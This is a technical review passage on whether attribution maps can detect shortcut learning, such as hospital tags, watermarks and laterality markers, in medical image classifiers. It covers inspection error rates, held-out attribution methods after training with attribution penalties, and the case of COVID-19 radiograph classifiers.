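The easiest case for an inspector is a visible marker that is already under suspicion. Adebayo and colleagues measured how well maps do in this case with the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. They treat values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. They defined three measures:

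- Known-confounder detection is the similarity between a reliant network's map of a tagged image and an ideal map that highlights only the tag. A high value is good.
- Cause for concern is the similarity between the reliant and the normal network's maps of images without the tag. A high value means that these maps would give an inspector no warning.
- False alarm is the similarity between the two networks' maps of tagged images. A high value means that an inspector might blame the normal network too. A variant compares the normal network's map with the ideal tag-only map.

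The experiments with a tag on hand radiographs tested input gradients, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation. SmoothGrad averages the input gradients over noisy copies of the image, and guided backpropagation discards negative signals on the way back through the network.

| Measure | Input gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
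| Known-confounder detection | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| False alarm, against tag-only map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| False alarm, between networks | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

Both reliant and normal networks produce maps that resemble the tag-only map fairly well, even though the tag hardly ever changes a normal network's predicted class. With input gradients, the similarity is 0.65 for the reliant network and 0.56 for the normal one. On knee radiographs, SmoothGrad barely separates them (0.49 against 0.48), and on dogs, the input gradient gives the normal network the higher similarity (0.76, against 0.71 for the reliant one). An inspector who failed every network whose map highlighted the tag would probably catch most reliant networks but would also fail many normal ones.

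Guided backpropagation gave the highest detection value on the hand radiographs and also the highest false-alarm values, as one would expect from a method that highlights visible edges whatever the network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the output of such methods hardly depends on the parameters in a network's later layers.

Blur was harder to detect than the tag. On hand radiographs, the detection values fell to between 0.13 and 0.21, so the maps of networks that relied on the blur bore little resemblance to the blurred region. This result is less certain than the one for the tag, because an appendix to the paper lists values between 0.49 and 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison.

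### What drives the attribution to a watermark

Clark and colleagues investigated why the maps of sound networks highlight markers. They made two copies of every test image, one with the watermark and one without, and computed maps for both with five attribution methods. For each map, they divided the average attribution of the pixels in the watermark's area by the average over the whole image. A ratio of 1 means the area gets the same average attribution as the rest of the image. The table shows the ratios for cat images with Integrated Gradients and with a common variant of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP).

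| Watermark in training | Integrated Gradients, image without watermark | With watermark | LRP, image without watermark | With watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | 1.11 | 1.89 | 1.01 | 2.11 |
| Half of each class | 1.03 | 1.72 | 0.99 | 1.77 |
| None | 1.17 | 2.44 | 1.13 | 3.18 |

Adding the watermark to a test image raised the ratio in every network, most of all in those trained without watermarks. An edge-detection filter applied to the same cat images, without any network, gave a ratio of 1.79. Across all the networks, whether the test image had the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the attribution method. Whether the watermark had predicted the class in training or had been spread evenly across classes explained only 2% to 3%.

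The figure of 2% to 3% somewhat understates the difference between the networks, because it is a share of all variation, including the large gap between images with and without a watermark. Among cat images with a watermark, the published averages and standard errors imply that the training data explain about 11% of the variation with Integrated Gradients. The ratios still overlap heavily. If they follow a bell curve, a cut-off halfway between the two averages would assign 64% of these maps to the right kind of network with Integrated Gradients and 69% with LRP, compared with 50% by guessing. Each published ratio is an average over five networks, so the maps of a single network would probably be harder to classify.

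The high ratios in networks that never trained on a watermark aren't necessarily errors. The AUC of these networks dropped from 0.90 to 0.87 when half of the test images had a watermark, so it probably disturbed their outputs. Clark and colleagues compared attribution with the watermark's role in training but didn't report how much the watermark changed each output. It would be wrong to conclude that such a network had learned a shortcut, but it might still fail claim (b), that the output stays the same when only the confounder changes. The balanced networks may also have used the watermark as a suppressor variable.

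In a further experiment, the researchers reversed the numerical encoding of the images, so that 1 meant black instead of white, and retrained the networks. The pictures were the same, and the AUCs changed by less than one percentage point. But in the networks trained with watermarks, the watermark now lowered the Integrated Gradients attribution in its area. A likely reason is that Integrated Gradients scales each pixel's attribution by the distance of its value from the baseline, which was zero in both encodings. Zero means black in the usual encoding and white in the reversed one, so the reversal brought a white watermark close to the baseline.

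Mount Sinai's inverted emergency radiographs are a real example of this kind of reversal. Unless a developer corrects these files first, the same metal token could get a high attribution in ward images and a low one in emergency department images, even if it affected the diagnosis equally in both.

### From cats and dogs to radiographs

The images in this experiment are not medical, so the result carries over only if, among other conditions, the marker stands out as clearly in a radiograph as the watermark did in a photograph. A metal token or a printed letter in a dark corner does so at least as well, but a thin drain crossing the ribs may not. The signs of disease also matter, because they compete with the marker for attribution. A faint patch of pneumonia has weaker edges than a cat's face, so a marker could dominate the map even more. Where the disease stands out, as some brain lesions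 do in magnetic resonance images, Clark and colleagues warn of the opposite mistake, that the map may look right only because the lesion is conspicuous.

Whether the result carries over to medical classifiers also depends on the network and the attribution method. The experiment used networks with three convolutional layers and images of 128 by 128 pixels, and most medical classifiers are much deeper. It didn't include Grad-CAM, which doesn't multiply by pixel brightness. The shortcut was also fairly mild. The confounded networks still had an AUC of 0.86 on images without watermarks, so they had learned a good deal about cats and dogs. If a network depended almost entirely on a marker, attribution maps might show this more clearly.

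The radiographs of Adebayo and colleagues provide a partial check, since their reliant networks changed their prediction to the confounded class in at least 85% of the cases tested. The false alarms also occur in these radiographs, where maps from normal networks highlighted the hospital tag on both hands and knees. The finding that training hardly affects the map holds less well. On hand radiographs, Integrated Gradients gave a similarity to the tag-only map of 0.67 for reliant networks and 0.46 for normal ones. An inspector could perhaps use this difference if maps from both kinds of network were available side by side.

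Evidence from photographs is harder to apply to radiographs when the confounder covers the whole image. Clark and colleagues trained networks to tell animals from vehicles after darkening half of the animal pictures and lightening half of the vehicle pictures. The AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when brightness no longer predicted the class. They stored each picture as separate channels for hue, lightness and saturation, and measured how much attribution went to lightness. With four of the five attribution methods, that share rose and fell with the test picture's brightness, regardless of how the network had been trained. A radiograph has only one channel, so an inspector couldn't use this comparison to check whether a classifier relies on a scanner's gain.

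### When nobody has named the confounder

An inspector who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at images without one, and the cause-for-concern measure represents this situation. On hand radiographs, its values were 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the methods, so the maps of reliant and normal networks were rather different. Adebayo and colleagues still conclude that the maps don't reveal the problem.

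The paper's conclusion is reasonable for an inspector who has one network and no normal counterpart to compare it with, but the measure is hard to interpret. Two equally good networks can produce quite different maps because their training started from different random values, as happened with the electrocardiogram classifiers discussed earlier. The paper doesn't report the similarity between two normal networks, so a value of 0.37 could reflect either the tag or ordinary variation between training runs.

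Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, found a more basic problem, which is that the measures barely distinguish ideal maps from noise. They tested the measures on hand-made maps. The ideal maps highlighted a stripe for reliant networks and the object for normal ones, and the random maps contained only noise. Known-confounder detection was 1.000 for the ideal maps and 0.965 for the noise, and cause for concern was 0.991 and 0.996. Adebayo and colleagues, by contrast, had estimated that two random images have a similarity close to zero. The same index evidently gives random images very different values in different set-ups, so its values mean little without a baseline from the same experiment.

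The 200-person study by Adebayo and colleagues avoids this difficulty because people, not an index, judged the networks. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers told only one of two groups, chosen at random, that the classifier might rely on spurious signals. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, concept scores, the most influential training images, or only the predictions. The table shows the median ratings.

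| Shown to participants | Not warned, normal network | Not warned, reliant network | Warned, normal network | Warned, reliant network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Without a warning, participants did not conclusively reject the network that relied on the confounder, whichever method they used. SmoothGrad maps lowered its median rating from 4 to 3, a statistically significant change, but 3 is the middle of the scale. With a warning, only the participants who saw concept scores rejected it. These scores measure how sensitive the network's output for a class is to a concept, such as a tag, that someone has defined with example images. They can reveal reliance on a tag only if someone has already thought to test for it.

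The study is weaker evidence about radiologists, because its participants judged pictures of dogs and about half had limited or no familiarity with machine learning. A radiologist knows that a hospital tag isn't anatomy and would probably react more strongly to a map that highlights one. But normal networks also produce such maps, so reacting more strongly would cause false alarms as well as catch networks that rely on the tag. The ratings can't show which effect would be larger, because a median doesn't show how many participants would have passed or failed each network.

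### Programs that read the maps

Maps may contain information about reliance that people can't see. To test this, Cardozo and colleagues replaced the human inspector with a second classifier, which receives a map and predicts whether it came from a reliant network. For each confounder, they trained 100 reliant and 100 normal networks to recognise simple computer-drawn shapes. They trained the second classifier on maps from 70 networks of each kind, then tested it on new images and on the remaining 30 networks of each kind. Its accuracy is called the Explainer Divergence Score, and a score of 0.5 means the maps gave it no usable information.

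With Integrated Gradients on flat shapes, the score was 0.80 for a small square in the corner, 0.83 for a stripe and 0.72 for noise over the whole image. On images of three-dimensional shapes, it was at least 0.987 for all three confounders. It stayed above 0.98 even for three-dimensional images that contained no confounder and belonged to a class the confounder had never marked. The researchers saw nothing in those maps that would help a person tell the networks apart. These scores are strong evidence that learning a shortcut can change a network's maps well beyond the shortcut's location.

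An inspector could not necessarily use this information on a new device. The map-reading classifier was trained on maps from 140 networks that all performed the same task, half of them trained with the confounder it had to detect, so the confounder was unknown only to an imagined human user. Anyone who could build such a collection would already know the confounder, and could insert it into test images to see whether the predictions changed.

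It is also unclear whether the classifier recognised networks that relied on the stripe or just networks that had seen it. The paper's overview describes the normal networks as trained on clean images. If so, the classifier may have detected only exposure to the stripe. A third group of networks, trained with the stripe spread evenly over the classes, would separate the two explanations. The watermark experiment had such a group, and there the maps of confounded and balanced networks were much more alike.

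Achara and colleagues ran a more realistic test on chest radiographs. They applied their audit, OSCAR, to networks that detect pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. The confounder was the patient's sex. Of the 10,000 training images, 4,975 showed women with an effusion and 4,975 showed men without one. Only 25 images showed women without an effusion, and 25 showed men with one.

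The audit compares how the audited network and a sex predictor rank the image regions, with a network trained on balanced data as the reference. It uses linear regression to remove from both rankings whatever the reference ranking can predict, then correlates what remains. A high partial correlation means that the audited network's ranking differs from the reference ranking in the same regions as the sex predictor's.

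The partial correlation was 0.90 to 0.92 for one common network design and 0.76 to 0.80 for another, depending on how the researchers divided the images into regions. It fell towards zero as they raised the share of training images that broke the pattern to 40%, while accuracy rose on the group of patients that the classifier served worst. On brain scans, where sex was the confounder for Alzheimer's disease, the partial correlation was 0.89. So these maps track reliance on a confounder, even one that a human reader can't easily see.

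The method depends on the comparison with the reference network. Without it, the correlation between the rankings of the audited network and the sex predictor on chest radiographs hardly changed as the shortcut weakened. This fits the watermark results. Much of any map reflects the images themselves, and the part that depends on the shortcut becomes visible only after averaging over many images and subtracting a suitable reference, which an inspector looking at single maps from a single network cannot do.

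Suppressing the regions that the audit identifies also helps show whether it found the right ones. Achara and colleagues reduced the weight of those regions inside the network at test time and increased the weight of regions aligned with the reference. In a similar experiment on photographs of faces, where sex was the confounder for hair colour, accuracy on the worst group rose from 21% to 75% in one network. Randomly rearranging the weights left it at 21% on average. On chest radiographs, worst-group accuracy rose only from 26% to 30% in one network and fell from 35% to 33% in the other. The audit had detected the dependence on sex in these radiographs but had not located the signs of sex well enough to remove that dependence, perhaps because they are spread over the whole chest.

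The audit also requires a record of the suspected attribute for each patient, enough balanced data for the reference network, and images aligned so that a given region shows the same anatomy in every patient. It doesn't need a mask, but it can't test for an attribute that nobody has recorded.

### How often a check would be wrong

None of these studies reports how often a network that relies on the confounder passes the check or how often a sound network fails it, and an inspector would need both rates. The similarity values of Adebayo and colleagues show that both errors are likely but not how frequent they are. The watermark study allows a rough estimate for single maps. The cut-off that classifies 64% of the maps correctly would miss about 36% of the maps from confounded networks and wrongly flag about 36% of those from balanced ones. The scores that Cardozo and colleagues report are accuracies,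 which combine misses and false alarms.

Achara and colleagues address false alarms with a permutation test, which shuffles the regions 10,000 times to see how large a correlation arises by chance. The test may treat correlations as significant too readily. In the first of the two designs, Grad-CAM produces a 7 by 7 grid, which the researchers enlarge and then divide into blocks, sometimes 196 or more. Neighbouring blocks therefore have similar values, but shuffling treats them as unrelated. With 196 unrelated blocks, a correlation of about 0.14 would be significant at the 5% level, while 49 blocks would require about 0.28. The strong correlations in the main experiments would pass either threshold, but a sound network with a correlation of 0.2 might be wrongly flagged. The experiments also show that the correlation shrinks as the shortcut weakens, but without a fixed cut-off, a miss rate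 cannot be calculated.

A check's sensitivity and false-alarm rate determine how much a pass lowers the probability that a device relies on a confounder. Suppose that 10 of 100 devices rely on a hospital tag. A check with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20% would pass 2 of those 10 and 72 of the other 90, so 2.7% of the devices that pass would rely on the tag. It would reject 8 devices that rely on the tag and 18 that don't. With a sensitivity of 64% and a false-alarm rate of 36%, 5.9% of the devices that pass would rely on the tag, compared with 10% before the check.

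Estimating how often an inspector misses a network that relies on a confounder requires testing many networks, not just many images, because maps from the same network tend to share the same faults. Adebayo and colleagues trained five networks for each condition. Even if an inspector had caught all five that relied on the confounder, the true miss rate could be as high as 45% at 95% confidence. Cardozo and colleagues held back 30 reliant networks for testing, and catching all of them would still leave a possible miss rate of almost 10%. To show that the miss rate is below 5%, an inspector would have to catch 59 reliant networks out of 59, and the result would apply only to networks and confounders like those in the test.

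## Checking a trained model with an attribution method it was not trained on

The networks in those experiments were not trained to produce clean attribution maps. An attribution penalty trains a network to do this, so a clean map from the same attribution method may show only that training reduced the penalty. One remedy is to inspect the network with an attribution method that was not used in training. This works if the new method's map highlights the confounder when the network relies on it and not otherwise.

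Recent studies don't always take this precaution. Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues (2026), in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification*, trained networks to tell men from women in photographs and penalised attribution outside the person's outline. They scored each penalised network with the same attribution method used in its penalty. The share of background pixels highlighted fell from 31% to 19–23%, while accuracy fell from 74.6% to 68.4–72.4%. The penalty evidently changed the maps, but these scores can't show whether the predictions depend less on the background. Sarpong and Commey argue more generally that training with an attribution penalty doesn't replace tests of faithfulness.

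### Six training methods and three attribution methods

In a broader comparison in 2022, Friedrich and colleagues trained networks with six of the methods described earlier and scored the maps that input gradients, Grad-CAM and LIME produced for each network. To compute the score, they set negative attributions to zero, rescaled the map to run from 0 to 1, and calculated the share of the confounder's pixels above a threshold, such as the average over all test maps. A score of 30% therefore means that 30% of the confounder's area is highlighted, not that the confounder receives 30% of the attribution.

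One of their datasets, DecoyMNIST, consists of handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. In the training images the square's shade depends on the digit, and in the test images it is random, so test accuracy checks claim (c), that performance holds when the confounder's link to the class is broken. The last three columns show how much of the square each attribution method highlighted.

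| Training | Test accuracy | Input gradient | Grad-CAM | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.9% | 23.1% | 38.7% | 59.8% |
| Input-gradient penalty | 98.8% | 0.0% | 13.3% | 32.1% |
| Grad-CAM penalty | 97.4% | 11.9% | 1.5% | 33.3% |
| Right for the Better Reasons | 99.1% | 2.0% | 15.2% | 37.7% |
| CDEP | 97.1% | 15.0% | 27.8% | 37.9% |
| HINT | 96.6% | 11.9% | 46.8% | 53.8% |
| Counterexamples | 98.9% | 7.3% | 14.7% | 36.9% |

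The input-gradient penalty raised accuracy to 98.8%, the same accuracy the network achieved when trained on digits without squares. By this measure the penalty had fully repaired the network, but LIME still highlighted 32.1% of the square. An inspector who used LIME as the held-out method and treated any substantial highlighting as a failure would have rejected a sound network.

A LIME score of about a third may mean very little, because noise alone could produce it. If the pixel scores were random, following a bell curve centred on zero, and the threshold were the average of the maps after negative scores were set to zero, about 35% of any region would exceed the threshold, whether or not the network used that region. The result for the network trained with counterexamples is consistent with this. That network had no penalty on any map and an accuracy of 98.9%, but its LIME score was 36.9%.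 The LIME score of a network trained on digits without squares would be the obvious baseline, but Friedrich and colleagues don't report one.

HINT, which rewards Grad-CAM attribution on the relevant pixels, produced an even more misleading result. On the digits, it raised accuracy by almost 18 percentage points, but Grad-CAM highlighted more of the square than before. On a similar dataset of clothing images, accuracy was 58.2%, against 58.3% for ordinary training, but the Grad-CAM score fell from 34.8% to 27.8%. In both cases, an inspector relying on the change in the Grad-CAM map would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the network.

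LIME was more informative on the clothing images, where accuracy varied more between training methods. Ranking the seven networks by LIME score, from lowest to highest, gives almost exactly the order of their accuracy. Only ordinary training and HINT, which differ in accuracy by 0.1 points, are swapped. Grad-CAM gave by far the best score, 4.6%, to the network trained with the Grad-CAM penalty, but that network's accuracy was only 78.6%, compared with 89.1% for training without the squares. LIME, the held-out method, therefore kept information about reliance on the squares that Grad-CAM had lost.

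An inspector would struggle to use this on a single network, though. The Grad-CAM-trained network had a LIME score of 38.1% on the clothing images and was only partly repaired. On the digits, the CDEP network had nearly the same LIME score, 37.9%, and an accuracy of 97.1%. A cut-off that suits one task may not suit another, and finding the right one requires networks whose reliance on the confounder the inspector already knows.

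### Coloured patches on skin photographs

The skin photographs in this comparison come from the ISIC19 collection and again show coloured patches beside many benign lesions. Friedrich and colleagues made two test sets with the same cancers, one in which every benign image shows a patch and one in which none does. A network that uses patches to classify lesions as benign should be more accurate on the set with patches.

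| Training | Accuracy with patches | Accuracy without patches | Input gradient | Grad-CAM | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.0% | 88.4% | 33.2% | 35.2% | 63.6% |
| Input-gradient penalty | 94.2% | 88.1% | 16.6% | 27.4% | 58.9% |
| Grad-CAM penalty | 92.3% | 88.4% | 11.9% | 0.9% | 34.7% |
| Right for the Better Reasons | 94.5% | 80.3% | 17.2% | 28.5% | 58.0% |
| CDEP | 92.3% | 87.9% | 25.5% | 5.4% | 67.4% |
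| HINT | 92.8% | 87.7% | 31.1% | 22.0% | 60.9% |
| Counterexamples | 92.6% | 87.5% | 32.7% | 36.6% | 61.5% |

The Grad-CAM penalty almost eliminated the patches from the Grad-CAM maps, lowering the score from 35.2% to 0.9%, but it changed the predictions much less. Accuracy without patches stayed the same, and the network was still 3.9 points more accurate on the set with patches, compared with 4.6 points for the ordinary network. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the trained networks still used the patches to some extent. The accuracy gap is only suggestive evidence of this, because benign lesions with a patch may be easier to classify for other reasons, and the two sets may contain different proportions of cancers.

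LIME highlighted 34.7% of the patches in this network, down from 63.6%. The repaired networks on the digits had similar LIME scores, so an inspector can't tell from this score whether a network still uses the patches.

CDEP is a clearer example of how a held-out method can show that an improvement is superficial. Its penalty uses contextual decomposition, so Grad-CAM and LIME are both held-out methods for this network. The Grad-CAM score fell from 35.2% to 5.4%, while the LIME score rose from 63.6% to 67.4%. Accuracy differed by 4.4 points between the two test sets, almost the same gap as after ordinary training, which fits the LIME result better. An inspector would have rejected the network using LIME but probably passed it using Grad-CAM.

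Friedrich and colleagues interpret the lower scores on the skin photographs as evidence that the training methods are useful, because the explanations improved even though accuracy did not. This interpretation holds only if the maps remained faithful, and Grad-CAM and LIME disagree, which is a reason to doubt that they did.

### A test of transfer in text classifiers

The most direct test of whether training on one attribution method changes the results of others is on text classification. In *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) trained a language model to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They added a penalty that grew as the attribution differed more from the words marked as the reason for the label. They then computed attributions with several other methods and used the AUC to measure how well each ranked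 the marked words above the rest.

The methods differ in how much of the network they cover. Attention weights determine how much information a layer takes from each word, and top-layer attention uses only the last layer's weights. Attention rollout combines the weights from all layers. Input times gradient multiplies each input value by its gradient, and DecompX tracks each word's contribution through the whole network. The last column gives the F1 score for classification.

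| Training | Top-layer attention | Attention rollout | Input times gradient | DecompX | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.356 | 0.279 | 0.507 | 0.575 | 0.930 |
| Top-layer attention, usual penalty | 0.786 | 0.279 | 0.506 | 0.578 | 0.936 |
| Top-layer attention, strict limit | 0.876 | 0.282 | 0.515 | 0.568 | 0.934 |
| Attention rollout, strict limit | 0.632 | 0.891 | 0.676 | 0.813 | 0.908 |
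| Input times gradient, strict limit | 0.639 | 0.429 | 0.815 | 0.648 | 0.906 |

The usual penalty on top-layer attention more than doubled the AUC for that method but barely changed it for the other attribution methods. Ferreira and colleagues examined the network layer by layer and found that only the top layer's attributions had moved towards the marked words. The layers below have already mixed information from different words, so the top layer can take its information from the marked words' positions while the prediction still depends on other words.

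When the usual penalty targeted attention rollout or input times gradient, it had little effect even on that method, because the researchers chose the penalty's strength by classification performance. They therefore trained further networks under a strict limit that forced the attribution loss close to its lowest achievable value. Under this limit, training on either of the two methods that cover all layers improved every other method's AUC but made classification worse. On longer film reviews from another source, the F1 score of the network trained on input times gradient fell from 0.910 to 0.758.

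These results suggest that a penalty on a single late layer is easy to satisfy without changing what the network uses. Grad-CAM also uses a single late layer, so a Grad-CAM penalty may have the same weakness. The evidence is indirect, because Ferreira and colleagues tested one language model on one task. They also judged reliance with other attribution methods rather than by changing the words and measuring the effect on the prediction.

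Transfer also occurs between some image methods. Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting (2023), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL*, added Integrated Gradients to the earlier experiments on digits. (XIL, or explanatory interactive learning, is their name for training with feedback on attribution maps.) After training with the input-gradient penalty, the share of the square highlighted by Integrated Gradients fell from 41.3% to 0.0%, although the penalty did not use this method. On images with several kinds of confounder, Dembinsky and colleagues found that improvements from penalising input gradients carried over well to related gradient methods but less consistently to LIME, SHAP and occlusion, which hides parts of the image.

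### Why the methods disagree

Attribution methods disagree partly because they measure different things. LIME hides whole patches of the image, so it could have detected what the input gradient missed in the earlier example of a marker with a flat gradient. But LIME's altered copies don't look like ordinary images, and a network may respond to the hidden patches in ways unrelated to how it classifies real patients.

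Two attribution methods can also disagree because they are computed at different layers. Rao and colleagues computed each method at the input, at intermediate layers and at the last layer so that they could compare methods at the same layer. An inspector who compares ordinary Grad-CAM with input gradients changes both the method and the layer.

Rescaling the maps adds to the disagreement. Suppose two methods both assign 0.2 to a corner, but the first assigns 2.0 to the brightest part of the lungs and the second assigns 0.4. Dividing each map by its own maximum gives the corner a value of 0.1 in the first map and 0.5 in the second. With a threshold of 0.3, the inspector would flag the corner only in the second map.

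Friedrich and colleagues also looked at 200 randomly chosen maps for each combination of training and attribution method, and found that two methods sometimes gave opposite explanations. In one example from the ordinary digit network, Grad-CAM didn't highlight the square at all, although the network's low test accuracy showed that it was using the square.

Choosing a held-out method therefore involves a trade-off. If the method is closely related to the one used in the penalty, training may have cleaned its map too. If it works very differently, the two methods' maps may differ even on a network that nobody has trained against a map. The drop in the Integrated Gradients score on digits is partly reassuring, because Integrated Gradients would have caught the marker with a flat gradient. But the drop also means that Integrated Gradients is a less independent check on a network trained with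 input gradients than its different name suggests.

When two methods disagree, someone has to decide which map is faithful. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) describes the paradox that people want explanations because they don't know precisely how a model behaves, but need that knowledge to judge the explanations. On the digits, test accuracy showed which map was faithful because the researchers knew the confounder and had randomised it. An inspector with that information would not need the maps to detect the shortcut.

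### What a pass is worth after training

A passed check is evidence against reliance only if networks that ignore the confounder pass more often than networks that rely on it. Let $p$ be the share of networks that rely on the confounder, $s$ the check's sensitivity and $a$ its false-alarm rate. Among the networks that pass, the share that rely on the confounder is

$$\frac{(1-s)\,p}{(1-s)\,p+(1-a)(1-p)}$$

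Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that 30 of the 100 networks submitted to an inspector rely on a hospital token. Before anyone trains against the check, it has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 40%, so 6 of the 30 networks that rely on the token pass, as do 42 of the 70 that don't. Of the 48 that pass, 6 rely on the token, or 12.5%. Now suppose that training against the attribution method cuts the sensitivity to 40% and leaves the false-alarm rate unchanged. Then 18 of the 30 pass along with the same 42, and 18 of the 60 that pass rely on the token. This is 30%, the same share as before the inspection, so a pass is no evidence that a network ignores the token.

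| Invented example | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Reliant share of networks that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network not trained against the check | 80% | 40% | 12.5% |
| Network trained against the check | 40% | 40% | 30% |
| Held-out method, partly affected by training | 60% | 40% | 22% |
| Two such methods with independent errors, both must pass | 84% | 64% | 16% |

The example keeps the false-alarm rate fixed, but training would probably lower that too, since the penalty also cleans the maps of networks that don't rely on the token. The check still wouldn't be informative, because if both rates fell to 5%, nearly every network would pass and the share would still be 30%. A pass could even be evidence of reliance if training made the maps of reliant networks cleaner than those of sound ones.

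The penalty may also repair some networks, which would lower $p$ before any inspection. If it removed reliance in half of the affected networks, $p$ would fall from 30% to about 15%. The developer could reasonably claim credit for this reduction, but would need to support the claim with tests of how well the penalty works. The clean map adds no evidence when the sensitivity and false-alarm rate are both 40%.

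None of these experiments measured how much training lowers a check's sensitivity. Friedrich and colleagues trained only five networks with each method, too few for a reliable estimate. But Ghitu and colleagues point out that attribution maps can be altered without changing predictions. An inspector therefore can't assume that the sensitivity measured on ordinary networks still applies. Dembinsky and colleagues relate the problem to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people optimise for it.

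### Secret methods, several methods and new confounders

An inspector could keep the held-out attribution method secret so that developers can't design a penalty specifically for it. But there are only a few widely used attribution methods, and training on one can change the maps of related methods, as the results for Integrated Gradients show. Secretly choosing Integrated Gradients would therefore provide little protection against a developer who had penalised input gradients.

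Keeping the method secret also offers less protection if developers can resubmit. In the invented example, the held-out check has a sensitivity of 60%, so a network that relies on the token has a 40% chance of passing. A developer who submits three such networks, with independent results, has a 78% chance that at least one passes. The inspector would have to limit the number of attempts or account for them when interpreting a pass. Secrecy also doesn't make the check more accurate. In the same example, the check rejects 18 networks that rely on the token and 28 that don't, so most of the rejected developers would have been rejected wrongly and would be unable to examine the method used.

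A reliant network is less likely to pass several held-out methods by luck than to pass one. In the table, requiring a network to pass two methods lowers the share of passing networks that are reliant from 22% to 16%, but it also rejects 64% of the sound networks. The calculation assumes that the methods make independent errors, and two gradient methods almost certainly don't. If the methods always erred on the same networks, adding more of them would leave the share at 22%.

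Developers can also train on several attribution methods, but those methods are then no longer held out. In their 2023 paper, Friedrich and colleagues combined the input-gradient penalty, the Grad-CAM penalty and Right for the Better Reasons. On the digits, the resulting network scored 0.0% with input gradients and Integrated Gradients and 3.5% with Grad-CAM. Its accuracy was 98.3% on the digits and 88.4% on the clothing images, compared with 98.8% and 89.4% for the input-gradient penalty alone. The combination made the maps cleaner without improving the predictions. Since accuracy was already close to its ceiling, we can't tell from this experiment whether the extra penalties reduced any remaining reliance.

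LIME still highlighted 27.9% of the square after this combined training. It is a more promising held-out method than another gradient method, because ordinary gradient-based training needs a map it can differentiate, and LIME doesn't directly provide one. A developer could still train many networks and submit the one with the cleanest LIME maps. An inspector would also need to calibrate LIME on similar networks before interpreting the result, because its scores are high on repaired networks.

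An inspector can instead keep the attribution method and look for confounders that the training masks didn't cover. Training has not directly optimised the map for these confounders, so the check should perform more as it does on ordinary networks. Friedrich and colleagues penalised input gradients on the coloured patches in the skin photographs, then examined the network with Grad-CAM. In one photograph, the map highlighted the dark corners, which they hadn't considered as a confounder, so the inspection gave them something new to investigate.

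Finding no new confounder would be much weaker evidence. The inspector has to recognise the feature on the map, and even when an ordinary network relies on a confounder, its maps often don't show this clearly. Adding a marker that never appeared in training to the test images doesn't help much, because the network can't have learned to associate it with a diagnosis. The dark corners are only a suspected shortcut. Friedrich and colleagues left the skin photographs out of their further experiments because of such possible confounders, and didn't test whether changing the corners would change the network's diagnosis.

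## Benchmarks and case studies of attribution maps on clinical images

The dark corners in the skin photographs were only a suspected confounder. Other researchers have followed up suspicious maps with experiments and confirmed that some of the confounders were real. These cases are the best argument for inspecting the attribution maps of medical classifiers.

### COVID-19 radiographs

In 2020, several groups reported neural networks that detected COVID-19 on chest radiographs with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) investigated what such networks had learned in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Radiographs of infected patients were scarce, so developers had taken them from one source and radiographs of uninfected patients from another. Any systematic difference between the two sources matched the diagnosis perfectly, which is close to what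 the researchers call worst-case confounding. Janizek explained in a news article from the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that this lets a network recognise datasets instead of disease.

DeGrave and colleagues recreated the situation with 408 COVID-19 images from scientific publications and other online sources, and 112,120 NIH radiographs of uninfected patients. Their network did well on new images from the same sources but lost half of its predictive performance on radiographs from Valencia in Spain. Simpler models generalised no better. The loss persisted when the researchers counted a Spanish patient as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease, so it was not explained by the labels meaning different things in the two datasets.

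DeGrave and colleagues therefore had good evidence of a shortcut before they looked at any maps, and the maps helped them identify it. Some maps highlighted the lungs, as they should, but many highlighted laterality markers, the letters that label the patient's left or right side. These markers differed in style between the two sources. Other maps highlighted arrows and annotations that appeared only in the COVID-19 source. Maps also highlighted the image edges, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart, which radiologists don't routinely use to assess COVID-19. The researchers took these as signs of how the patient was positioned and which way the X-rays passed through the body.

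They then tested two of these suspicions by editing radiographs. When they swapped the laterality markers of a COVID-19 image and an uninfected one, the marker style common among COVID-19 images raised the predicted odds of the disease, and the other style lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect. Moving the collarbone region to the top edge of the image, where it tended to lie in images from the COVID-19 source, also raised the predicted odds. A generative network trained to make uninfected radiographs resemble COVID-19 ones, and vice versa, also altered the markers and the image borders.

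These edits showed that the network relied on the markers and the position of the shoulders. The evidence about the diaphragm and the outline of the heart is weaker, because it rests mainly on the maps and on what the researchers knew about patient positioning.

DeGrave and colleagues conclude that developers should have to use explainability methods before a classifier reaches patients, because a test at a new hospital can miss a shortcut. They found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-rays in both the original and the Spanish images. If either feature is linked to COVID-19 in both places, a classifier can use it as a shortcut without losing performance at the second hospital.

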